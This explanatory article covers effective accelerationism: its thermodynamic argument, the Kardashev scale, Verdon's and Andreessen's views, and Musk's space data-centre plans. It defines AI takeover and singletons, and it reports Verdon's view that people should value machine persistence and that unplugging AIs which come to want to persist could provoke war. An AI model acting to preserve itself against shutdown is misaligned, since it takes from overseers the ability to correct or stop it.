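# Effective accelerationism and the case for fast AI as a mark of prosperity

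## Energy, growth and the origins of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (usually shortened to e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that wants technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, to advance as fast as possible. A handful of pseudonymous writers started it on Twitter in 2022, and by the end of 2023 several well-known Silicon Valley investors had put the label in their profiles. Its supporters oppose most regulation of AI and think the researchers who warn of an AI catastrophe are holding back progress. Unlike most technology enthusiasts, the founders of e/acc argue from physics. They hold that life and civilisation thrive by capturing energy, and that more capable AI will help to capture more of it. Companies and governments make a related claim without the physics, that fast AI development shows a nation or civilisation is prospering.

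### Free energy, entropy and dissipation

The total amount of energy never changes, so strictly speaking it can't run out. When people "use" energy, they turn it from a form that can do work into one that cannot.

Only a small part of the heat in a mug of coffee can be turned into work. A quarter of a litre at 80°C gives up about 63 kilojoules of heat as it cools in a 20°C kitchen. Even a perfect engine running between the hot coffee and the cooler air could turn only about 5.7 kilojoules of that heat, or 9%, into work, such as driving a fan. Without an engine, all 63 kilojoules go into warming the kitchen slightly, and the heat is then of no use for driving anything.

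Free energy is the part of the energy that could have done work. Physicists write it as F = U − TS, where U is the object's internal energy, T is the temperature in kelvins and S is the entropy. For an object hotter than its surroundings, T is the temperature of the surroundings. As the coffee cools, U falls by 62.8 kilojoules and TS falls by 57.1, so F falls by the difference, 5.7 kilojoules.

Entropy is a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what we see. When a cup of hot coffee sits in a cool room, much of the energy is concentrated in the coffee, and the molecules can share it in relatively few ways. Once everything is lukewarm, the same energy can spread over the mug, the table and the air in vastly more ways. The coffee loses entropy as it cools, but the room gains more. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases.

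Dissipation is the turning of free energy into heat, which raises entropy. Coffee left on the table dissipates its 5.7 kilojoules without doing any work. The fan would use that energy to create a breeze, but friction would soon bring the air to rest and dissipate the energy as heat. The kitchen would end up with the same entropy either way.

Two-thirds of the world's energy supply goes to waste as heat, Phil MacDonald of the energy think tank Ember writes in his foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Most of the remaining third becomes heat too, after it has moved a car or lit a room. Living things also depend on dissipating energy. A plant or animal keeps its body in order by taking in free energy, as sunlight or food, and giving off heat, which raises the entropy of its surroundings by more than enough to offset the order inside. The founders of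 e/acc started from this fact.

### The Kardashev scale

E/acc also measures progress by energy use. Verdon, the physicist behind the movement's best-known account, has described its aim as climbing the "Kardashev gradient". The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by whether they use the power of a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). People usually picture a Type II civilisation with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors around a star that together capture most of its light.

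The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964 to help in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He assumed that a civilisation would use some share of its power for signals, so one with more power would be easier to detect. He was classifying possible radio sources, and the idea that humanity ought to climb the scale needs a separate defence.

The gaps between the types are enormous, and in 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan filled them with a formula:

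K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts (joules per second), and log₁₀ P is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give P. The Energy Institute puts world energy supply in 2025 at a little over 600 exajoules, an exajoule being 10¹⁸ joules. The International Energy Agency's figure is 655 exajoules, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so either figure comes to roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73 for today's world.

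| | Power in watts | K |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity in the early 1970s (Sagan's estimate) | 10¹³ | 0.70 |
| Humanity in 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Type I on Sagan's formula | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.13 |
| Type II on Sagan's formula | 10²⁶ | 2.00 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |
| All the stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 |

Because the scale is logarithmic, each further 0.1 needs ten times the power. Humanity has doubled its power use since Sagan made his estimate, which moved it up the scale by 0.03. Type I requires about 500 times today's power use, and Type II requires ten billion times as much as Type I. The thresholds are conventions. Kardashev set his own Type I at about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to humanity's power use in 1964, and later writers raised the threshold.

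P covers all the power a civilisation uses, including what it wastes. By MacDonald's figure, an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, so a world that switched to electric cars and changed nothing else would travel just as far but rank slightly lower on the scale.

### Land's idea of capitalism as an intelligence

The founders added the physics themselves. The accelerationism is older and comes mostly from the English philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, an experimental group at the University of Warwick that mixed philosophy with science fiction and the occult. The group also coined the word "hyperstition" for a belief that helps to make itself true by changing what people or machines do. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes three decades of work by Land on how capitalism and artificial intelligence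 reinforce each other and how little room they leave for human choice.

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land explained the idea by contrasting capitalism with a thermostat. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct a room's temperature when it drifts from the set level. Land saw capitalism as positive feedback: commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and each round makes the next one faster. In his account, nothing outside this loop sets its purpose, mankind is "its temporary host, not its master," and the loop runs increasingly by itself as it tightens.

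The fullest explanation in the e/acc literature of why such a loop might be called an intelligence comes from Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a numbered list written for a newsletter, which became the movement's main statement of theory. They treat firms and states as "meta-organisms", wholes that emerge from many people acting together. These compete for resources, and the market moves resources towards the ones that prove useful to the larger whole. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because this process lets civilisation find and exploit opportunities with nobody in charge. They credit Land with stressing the point earlier.

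Markets do solve allocation problems that no participant understands, and solving problems is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. But evolution also solves problems without understanding, and it has produced parasites as readily as eyes. Being clever in this sense doesn't determine whom a process benefits, and Land and his admirers in Silicon Valley disagree about who benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint", according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. Yet Andreessen writes in his own *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that the "techno-capital machine" works for us, which is close to the reverse of Land's view.

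### "Beff Jezos", "Bayeslord" and the name

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos later admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. It is not quite clear who else deserves credit. A newsletter from the same month had four pseudonymous authors, including Jezos and another user called Bayeslord, and the notes of 10 July 2022 refer readers to an "original post" by someone called Swarthy. Most later accounts name Jezos and Bayeslord as the founders.

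"Effective" is a jab at effective altruism, a community whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them came to believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and they urge AI companies to be careful. E/acc supporters call such people "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists, and think this fear has made the technology industry timid about its own work. E/acc supporters' own politics are mixed. An informal Twitter poll cited by The New Atlantis split about evenly between left and right, though such polls are weak evidence.

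On 1 December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, and backed the identification with a voice analysis by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver. Verdon confirmed it the next day by posting a photograph under his real name. The Fortune article *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) described him as a former quantum computing engineer at Google. That background partly explains why a movement about technology policy talks so much about thermodynamics. Verdon had also co-founded Extropic in 2022 to build a new kind of chip for AI. He therefore stands to gain if AI grows quickly, although this has no bearing on whether his arguments are sound.

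By then the label had spread well beyond the people who coined it. Andreessen used it, as did Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and many people who had probably never read the July notes. The movement has at least two strands. Andreessen emphasizes human benefit, arguing that more technology will cure more of our problems. Verdon and Bayeslord wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence matters to them whether or not it is human. An argument that refutes one strand may therefore not apply to the other.

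### Two other movements with the same name

Land did not call his philosophy accelerationism. The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys brought the word into use in 2010 to criticize French thinkers who hoped to break capitalism by pushing it further. The most quoted source for this idea is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari recommended that revolutionaries "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it. Since 2010, people with very little in common have taken up the name.

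Left-wing accelerationists want to keep the technology that capitalism has produced and get rid of capitalism. They think automation could free people from work if someone other than the owners of capital controlled it. In their founding text, the *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek urged the left to recover what they called its suppressed accelerationist tendency, as Cunningham recounts in *A Marxist Heresy*. Land thought the project hopeless because, in his view, capital is whatever drives acceleration, so the two cannot be separated. E/acc sides with Land on this and relies on markets throughout.

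Among far-right extremists, "accelerationism" means committing acts of terror to provoke racial conflict and bring society down, in the hope of building a white ethnostate on what is left. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, traces official alarm about this movement to March 2019, when a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and published a manifesto with a section on accelerationism. When Australia raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024, the head of its security agency listed "accelerationists" among the dangers, referring to these extremists. E/acc has no part in this movement. Its supporters want existing institutions to produce more, sooner, and do not want society to collapse.

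### The vocabulary of the safety debate

Supporters of e/acc defined it in opposition to AI safety, and much of the argument between the two sides uses terms from AI safety. Both sides expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to matter more than any earlier technology. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend, and to keep doing so as it becomes more capable. The founders of e/acc do not reject work on it. Bayeslord, quoted in The New Atlantis, called "reliability engineering" valuable and objected to letting fear guide policy.

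In a takeover, an AI system, or a small group using AI, seizes decisive control over the world. If no rival could check the winner afterwards, the result would be a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level. A world government could also be a singleton, so the word does not imply that a machine is in charge or that anyone seized power by force.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's value. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, such as a takeover that left everyone alive under a ruler who wasted nearly all of that value.

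A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. For most people energy is instrumental. They use gas or electricity because they want a warm house. The July 2022 notes are unclear about which kind of goal energy is. In one place Verdon and Bayeslord write of turning free energy into "utility", which suggests that energy is a means to something good. In another they write that the universe favours matter that turns free energy into entropy, though this also happens without any help when a mug of coffee cools.

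## The thermodynamic case for acceleration

Verdon has defended e/acc with the same argument since 2022. He thinks physics shows which way life and civilisation are heading, and that people do best when they help that process along. His main written statement is still *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022. In December 2023, a few weeks after Forbes revealed his name, he discussed the ideas for almost three hours with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2023) contains much of the reasoning that the notes leave out. His latest long account is a July 2026 interview with Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, which Hsu released as *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (Manifold, 2026).

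He still draws on physics. In March 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Going by the chapter list of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), they spent about twenty minutes on thermodynamics and entropy before turning to their main disagreement.

Verdon's interviews are a better guide to his views than his tweets. He told Manifold that social media pushes every debate to two extremes, so he created the character Beff Jezos to take the position furthest from the one then common in AI companies.

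### The argument in four steps

1. Matter that captures and dissipates more free energy is likelier to persist. Verdon takes this from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how matter with a supply of energy can rearrange itself to absorb more of it. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that paths which capture more free energy and give off more heat are "exponentially more likely", meaning that each extra unit of heat multiplies the odds instead of adding to them. His example was a person and a rock of the same mass. The person gives off far more heat, about 100 watts at rest, and unlike the rock goes looking for more fuel.

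2. Life, intelligence and markets are successive forms of this process. A living thing that copies itself leaves more bodies to burn free energy, so Verdon and Bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of the physics. Intelligence does the same job on a shorter timescale. A species of bird may need thousands of generations to evolve a better beak, but a clever bird can learn in an afternoon to open a milk bottle. Consciousness, they suggest, appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. Firms, states and markets come next, because they find and use resources that no single person could. The average person's share of the world's energy supply is now about 2,400 watts, some 24 times what the body itself runs on.

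3. Energy capture is therefore an objective measure of progress. A joule is the same for every observer, whereas economic output depends on a currency whose own value moves, and happiness depends on who is reporting it. Hsu offered an illustration that Verdon accepted. Aliens who visited the solar system today would find some cities, some satellites and a probe or two on the way out. If they came back later and found us capturing half the Sun's output, they could tell that we had advanced without knowing anything about what we enjoy. For a whole civilisation, Verdon's measure is the Kardashev scale.

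4. So people should speed the process up. Verdon called this the core of e/acc in 2023: "that process is good and we should keep it going". He gave Fridman two reasons. The process produced us, which in his view makes us responsible for extending it, and a larger civilisation could support many more people, to whom we also owe something.

AI is central to this argument because Verdon thinks a shortage of intelligence keeps most of the universe's free energy out of reach. He told Manifold that discoveries arrive at random. If each capable mind averages λ breakthroughs a year, N minds average λN. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train another scientist, while a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI model in minutes. He hopes that enough artificial minds could make nuclear fusion work, which many clever physicists have so far failed to do. Fusion would then power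 more AI, which would find more energy.

### Entropy production, captured energy and persistence

Verdon wants three things to grow, and he often mentions them together. Entropy production is how fast entropy rises as free energy turns into heat. Free energy captured is the amount an organism or civilisation obtains and uses for itself, measured in joules, or in watts as a rate. Persistence is how long the organism or civilisation lasts.

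As a young forest grows, its trees can catch more sunlight each year, give off more heat and become harder to kill. These three changes don't always happen together, but cases like this make it natural to speak of them as one thing.

Flaring unwanted gas at a wellhead produces the same entropy as burning it in a power station, once all the station's electricity has turned into heat. But only the power station captures any of the free energy. Capture can also happen long before most of the entropy appears. Swamp plants captured sunlight 300 million years ago, and some of the energy they stored lay underground as coal until people dug it up and burned it.

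Persistence is the easiest of the three to separate from the others. In 2005, researchers in Israel planted a date seed about 2,000 years old, found at the fortress of Masada, and it grew. It had lasted all that time without capturing any energy. The first stage of a Saturn V moon rocket, by contrast, used about 2,000 tonnes of propellant in under three minutes and then fell into the Atlantic.

Verdon starts from entropy production, measures progress by captured energy and, in the recent form of his argument, aims at persistence. Someone maximising one of these would use resources quite differently from someone maximising another.

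### From the "will of the universe" to persistence

In 2022 the stated aim of e/acc was to follow the "will of the universe". Verdon and Bayeslord meant that people should embrace the physical tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations that are better at finding free energy. They wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that it is thermodynamically "more optimal" for more living things to turn free energy into entropy faster, and that e/acc means having faith in this process.

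The religious tone was partly a joke. Verdon told Fridman that he and his allies talked about thermodynamics as their god because it was fun and outsiders couldn't tell whether they were serious. The joke lasted for some time, and Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), a December interview, opens with a line from the Beff Jezos account about building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

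By July 2026 Verdon was basing his argument on persistence instead of the universe's will. He told Manifold that every system adapts to last as long as it can, and that it lasts by predicting its surroundings and capturing free energy. He judges how advanced a form of life is by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it survives. He wants to maximise civilisation's "coherence time", a term from quantum computing, his old field, for how long a quantum bit keeps its state before noise scrambles it.

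His main scientific reference also changed, from England's work in 2022 to mostly that of the neuroscientist Karl Friston in 2026. Friston holds that living things survive by keeping surprise low. A fish on a riverbank, for example, is in a surprising state for a fish, and it dies if it cannot get back to the water. Friston uses the term "free energy" for a statistical upper limit on how surprising a creature's sensations are, given its own model of the world. Living things try to keep this quantity low, even as they capture free energy in the physicist's sense. Verdon connects the two by arguing that a creature that predicts its surroundings well will also find more fuel. He said he was working with people from Friston's laboratory and hoped to set out the theory in peer-reviewed papers.

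The change is mostly one of emphasis. The 2022 notes already described life as matter that arranges itself for its own "preservation and replication", and called for new sources of energy to maintain life and intelligence. But they used persistence to explain why matter behaves as it does, while in 2026 Verdon presented it as the goal, with captured free energy as the measure of success.

Verdon's practical advice has changed least. Hsu asked what he would tell a technically gifted young man who had become too frightened of AI to function well. Verdon told him to follow the "Kardashev gradient". In mathematics, the gradient of a function points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Verdon meant that each person should choose, from the options open to them, the one that does most to raise civilisation's energy use. For one person that might be a rocket company, and for another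 a return to university to study biophysics. He said he had done the same when he left a secure career in quantum computing to design more efficient AI chips. The phrase was already in use in 2023, when Fridman read out an e/acc post that listed climbing the gradient among the movement's four goals, with nuclear fission as the likely first step. The other three were human flourishing through growth in population and the economy, artificial general intelligence, and travel to other planets and stars.

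At the end of the 2026 interview Verdon named something else as "the ultimate good", namely the total intelligence of a civilisation. He works it out as a product:

total intelligence = power used × intelligence per watt

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Verdon guessed, without much confidence, that Anthropic's Mythos model needs about a megawatt, or 50,000 times as much. He hopes Extropic's hardware will deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. By this formula, a more efficient chip does as much good as a new power station, as long as nobody uses less power because of it.

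### Why he rejects pleasure and pain

Verdon presents energy as a replacement for pleasure minus suffering (hedonic utilitarianism), the measure of value he associates with effective altruism. He acknowledged in 2026 that he didn't know whether all effective altruists accept that measure.

His older objection is that it rewards the wrong things. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared it to a loss function in machine learning, which is the number a system learns to make as small as possible. If the loss function is badly chosen, the system will find an easy way to lower it that nobody wanted. People in a society that minimised suffering and maximised pleasure might end up scrolling through TikTok all day or wiring electrodes into their brains. They would feel good for a while, but the society would then decay because nobody was doing anything productive. He also thinks the measure draws clever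 people into causes he regards as distractions, such as the suffering of farmed shrimp. He told Fridman that physical energy, by contrast, is hard to game.

By 2026 he had added a theory of what pleasure and pain are for. He told Manifold that pain is "just a gradient of your estimator of persistence", meaning the body's running guess about whether things are getting more or less dangerous. In his account, a burn hurts because burns can kill, and the end of a relationship hurts because it lowers a person's chances of passing on genes or ideas.

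Verdon calls pleasure a biased and noisy estimate of persistence, meaning that it errs partly in a consistent direction and partly at random. The taste for sugar could be an example of bias, since it served people well when ripe fruit was scarce but misleads them in a supermarket. He argues that we should therefore aim at persistence directly and measure it in physical units. He compares critics who find this inhuman to people who were angry with Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre.

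Earlier in the same interview, he said that people should avoid causing unnecessary suffering on the way to the future. He also expects growth to bring longer and healthier lives.

### People, machines and the "ape body"

The founders have no allegiance to the biological substrate because their measure of progress takes no account of what a civilisation is made of. Verdon and Bayeslord added a practical reason in the 2022 *Notes*, arguing that most free energy lies beyond the Earth and that intelligence will have to move out of biological bodies to spread to the stars. Verdon called himself a post-humanist. The two told those who fear new kinds of mind that we would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had been able to prevent its own offshoots. They did not worry that unconscious machines might inherit the universe, because they expected conscious minds to outcompete "zombie"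 ones.

In 2026, Hsu told Verdon that some people are attached to this "ape body" and that no improvement elsewhere would make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon replied that he understood the attachment, since evolution gives every creature a bias towards its own genes, but that he wanted to view all the competitors impartially. He then described the paths he thinks are open. People can stay as they are and slowly become less fit for a changing world. They can change their genes quickly, perhaps with AI as a guide. They can merge with machines, which he thinks has begun with phones and smartwatches. There will also be machines with no tie to humans, perhaps in a ring of computers around the Sun. He expects all of this to happen and said he was at peace with it.

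However, he expects the future to include many humans. He told Fridman that the most likely outcome was people augmenting themselves with AI, and he doubted that AI alone would outperform the combination. He said that buyers choose the AI systems that are useful to them, and compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs. In 2026 he called the biological substrate "totally underexplored" and proposed redesigning human genes for life on Mars, because the alternative was to let large numbers of settlers die while the population adapted through evolution.

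He also wants alignment to run in both directions, with people learning to value the persistence of machines. He told Manifold that present systems have little or no interest in keeping themselves going. They start up, read some notes, do a piece of work and shut down. If they develop that interest, he thinks a human movement to unplug the machines could provoke the war it fears, which would be a case of hyperstition.

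### The argument from variance

Verdon next argues that a civilisation should keep trying many technologies and ways of life at once, in competition with each other, because nobody knows in advance which will capture the most energy or last the longest. He calls this keeping variance high, and he cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that ties how fast a population improves to how much its members vary in fitness. This argument explains why supporters of a movement founded on physics say so much about regulation.

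Regulators find varied systems hard to manage and try to simplify them, so central control lowers variance. In the *Notes*, Verdon and Bayeslord gave several reasons to expect central control to fail. Regulators can foresee a rule's direct effects and perhaps what follows from those, but an economy is chaotic, so small errors grow. Information also degrades as it passes up a hierarchy. The two writers thought total surveillance would not solve the problem, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to a model simple enough for people to understand. Finally, whoever corrupts the people at the top controls everything below them.

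Verdon gave Fridman the example of a company with 10,000 employees who all report to the chief executive. Even an AI chief executive, he said, would struggle to take in that much information and steer the whole firm. Real companies have layers of management. A programmer makes decisions about the code every day, and a manager checks in once a week. Verdon thinks layers are a better way to control any large system, and he sees market economies as the same arrangement on a larger scale.

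Hsu suggested keeping as much variance as possible while cutting off the small chance of an outcome that is terrible for humans, a compromise he thought AI safety researchers would offer. Verdon told him that nobody can make that trade, because the most valuable inventions are also rare events that no one predicted, and rules strict enough to prevent the worst surprises would also prevent the best ones. He said a society under such rules would become rigid and crack when the world around it changed.

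### "Accelerate or die"

In 2023 Verdon told Fridman that the choice was to "grow or die", and in 2026 he told Hsu that his message had always been "accelerate or die". He means this mainly as a prediction. The surroundings of every living thing, company and culture keep changing, so anything that stays the same fits them less and less well. He argues that this applies to individuals too, because people who build useful technology gain money and status, and spread their ideas and genes more than people who retreat to a bunker.

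Verdon sometimes puts this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. In this sense, something persists if the future contains a lot of information about it. Moving quickly therefore carries a risk that the slogan leaves out. He told Manifold that things die out if they change too slowly, but end up with little in common with what they started as if they change too fast.

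Hsu applied the slogan to politics. He argued that if half the world slowed AI down and the other half sped it up, the fast half would come to dominate. People who want AI to slow down therefore need every country to agree, and an authority strong enough to enforce the agreement. Verdon accepted this reasoning and thought the authority would have to police every chip and every hobbyist in a basement. He thought this would also leave civilisation poorer and more fragile. He compared a possible Earth that kept accelerating with one that chose control, and only the first had the technology to deflect an asteroid.

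### AI in the hands of one company or government

Verdon believes AI could cause a catastrophe, and the kind he fears most is tyranny. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that one of the biggest existential risks was control of AI by very few people, especially a mix of technology companies and the state. He said they might even persuade the public that AI had never existed. He thought such tyranny was far more likely than a machine uprising, since history has many examples of people doing terrible things with concentrated power.

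In 2026 he explained the mechanism as a gap in capability. A party whose AI is much stronger than everyone else's can model the others' thinking accurately enough to steer them. He described how this could begin with good intentions. Governments accept that AI is dangerous, bring the leading laboratories under a world authority and take the technology away from the public. The authority then has a singleton AI that can manufacture consent for anything, and democracy becomes an illusion. If each large country built its own singleton, he expects they might go to war with each other.

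He does not think putting decent people in charge would help. He called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a good person, but said that a single centre of power attracts people who are not good, and they need to capture only it. He pointed to November 2023, when a handful of OpenAI directors came close to destroying the company by trying to remove its chief executive.

His remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, through open-source models and personal AI systems that people own and run themselves. He wants American free-speech protections to cover what AI systems write, and an equivalent of the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms, for the computing power AI needs. Reason put the second idea in the headline of its 2024 interview.

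He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks a balance with central control is important. In his view, only a little information can reach the top of a large society, so only a few broad decisions should be made there. He gave the example of the US Federal Reserve, which sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He said some regulation of AI might be acceptable on this model, but nothing proposed so far had the right scope. He wants no regulation until people understand how the technology works.

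He may be overstating how far he has moved. In 2022 he and Bayeslord already counted hierarchies of control as part of a civilisation's intelligence, and in 2023 he told Fridman that the best arrangement lay somewhere between centralisation and decentralisation. He also said then that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does. His new position in 2026 is that he can imagine accepting some rules written specifically for AI.

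## Fast AI as proof of national and civilisational prosperity

Most executives and politicians who want fast AI talk about prosperity and never mention thermodynamics. They often treat three claims as one, though each needs a different kind of evidence.

People claim that building AI fast causes prosperity, that it displays prosperity, and that the energy use behind it is itself prosperity. One could make the same three claims about a high-speed railway. The railway may make a country richer by getting people to better jobs. It may also show foreigners that the country is rich and competent enough to build one, even if the trains are half-empty. Someone might even hold that the country is prosperous simply because its trains use so much electricity, wherever they go.

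Economists can check the claim that fast AI causes prosperity against wages and output. As a display of prosperity, fast AI works if it impresses the people watching, whether or not anyone is better off. No measurement could settle whether energy use is itself prosperity, because that is a dispute about what "prosperity" should mean. Verdon comes closest to equating the two outright. Andreessen relies mostly on the causal argument, the governments in Washington and Beijing on the causal and display arguments, and Elon Musk has used all three in a single memo.

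### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The best-known version of the argument about civilisation as a whole is Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Fortune (2023) reasonably called it an effective-accelerationist manifesto, since its list of "patron saints" begins with Beff Jezos and Bayeslord.

Andreessen thinks everything good depends on growth, which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich societies are having fewer children and resources have limits, so in the long run only technology can keep growth going. Better technology lets a firm make more from the same inputs. Prices fall, and buyers spend what they save on new things that other firms invent. He calls this loop the techno-capital machine, a term he credits to Land.

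The machine needs intelligence to produce ideas and energy to carry them out. Andreessen wants to put the two in a "positive feedback loop, and drive them both to infinity". AI might help engineers design cheaper reactors, for instance, which would lower the cost of electricity and therefore of running AI.

He would raise everyone to the energy use "we" have now, presumably the American level of roughly 9,000 watts a person, and then multiply it by 1,000. For today's 8.2 billion people, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts, or two-fifths of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He also thinks the population could easily grow to 50 billion, which at the same rate would require more than twice the total sunlight reaching the Earth.

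Andreessen wants a lot of energy, but his manifesto treats it as a means to cheap goods. He approves of the designer Buckminster Fuller's idea that technology lets people do more and more with less and less, and he writes that "the measure of abundance is falling prices". By that measure, a switch to electric cars is a gain if it makes travel cheaper, even though it lowers a civilisation's Kardashev rating.

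In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith points out that economic output is not the same as resource use, and defends technology because it gives people more choices. He is content for the population to shrink if people choose to have fewer children, whereas Andreessen lists depopulation among his enemies.

To support the claim that technology benefits everyone, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. The estimate is a fair reply to anyone who thinks inventors keep all the gains. But it is an average over decades of American business, and it doesn't show how the other 98% is divided or whether a technology should arrive in five years or fifteen. Andreessen makes the case for speed on moral grounds, arguing that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have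 prevented, and that allowing those deaths is a form of murder. He counts "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society.

In the manifesto, Andreessen also traces a nation's economic, cultural and military strength to its technological strength, and warns that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals.

### SpaceX and the "sentient sun"

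On 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI. Scientific American reported that the combined business was worth $1.25 trillion. In a memo on SpaceX's website, Musk argued that the Earth can't supply the electricity and cooling that AI will need, whereas satellites in the right orbit have sunlight almost all the time. He proposed using a million satellites as data centres and called them "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in Cosmic Log's *Elon Musk lays out a new vision as SpaceX acquires xAI* (2026).

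The memo combines all three claims. The satellites would run AI services for billions of people and pay for bases on the Moon and a civilisation on Mars, which is a claim about cause. It treats climbing the Kardashev scale as an achievement in its own right. Musk's stated goal of "scaling to make a sentient sun", which Fortune (2026) also quotes, is hard to read as anything but display.

The first step would be small. If each satellite had about 100 kilowatts of solar power, roughly as much as the International Space Station, a million of them would supply 100 gigawatts. That would raise humanity's current power use by half a percent and its Kardashev rating by 0.0002. Reaching Type II would take an increase of 1.27.

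Musk's later steps are much larger. He wrote that factories on the Moon could send 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year and so capture a "non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power. A thousand terawatts is fifty times what humanity uses now, but adding that much every year would take nearly four billion years to reach 1% of the Sun's output, so the plan works only if the factories keep multiplying. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, which reprints much of the memo, includes Musk's remark that a millionth of the Sun's energy is over a million times what civilisation uses, though the figure is closer to twenty million.

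The launch plans are also far from current practice. SpaceX's factory makes about 70 satellites a week, and at that rate a million would take 275 years. Musk expects the company's new rocket, Starship, to launch every hour carrying 200 tonnes. At that pace, SpaceX would need only a day and a half to launch as much as it had put into orbit up to March 2026. Jim Cashel, author of a book about global broadband, told Cosmic Log that the million figure was "essentially fantasy at this point" and convenient publicity for a sale of shares.

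SpaceX filed to sell shares, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, refers to the Kardashev scale. The glossary defines a Type II civilisation as one that uses its star's energy "to power unprecedented growth". The company writes that an expanding spacefaring civilisation will bring "an age of abundance" and eventually reach Type II. It contrasts American electricity generation, which barely grew from 2008 to 2023 and has since grown by less than 3% a year, with China's, which has grown about twice as fast. SpaceX proposes using solar energy in space to overcome the electricity shortage and compete with China.

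SpaceX's prospectus uses the size of the Sun to suggest the size of its market. PYMNTS covered the company's market estimate in *SpaceX IPO Filing Ties 93% of $28.5 Trillion Market to AI*. SpaceX expects to begin launching AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest, and SpaceWar noted that the company's assets included almost $24 billion of servers and networking equipment but no orbital data centres yet. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* mocked how cautious the company became when it had to list the risks for investors.

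The accounts also show why heavy spending on AI is poor evidence of prosperity. In 2025 SpaceX's AI business took in $3.2 billion and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion, the largest of any division, yet its capital spending exceeded that of rockets and satellite internet combined. Anyone judging SpaceX by how fast it was building data centres would have picked AI as the prosperous division rather than satellite internet, which made an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

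The Kardashev idea also affects Musk's pay. One of his SpaceX share awards depends on the company's market value and on data centres outside the Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing. Kerber, reporting for Reuters, compared that to 100,000 one-gigawatt nuclear reactors. It is about five times the power humanity now uses. According to The Edge Singapore, the award would be worth nearly $160 billion if SpaceX met all the goals.

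### AI and American greatness

US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said AI would make people "more productive, more prosperous and more free" (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). The future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, he said, not "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press saw the speech as a rebuke to Europe's efforts to regulate AI.

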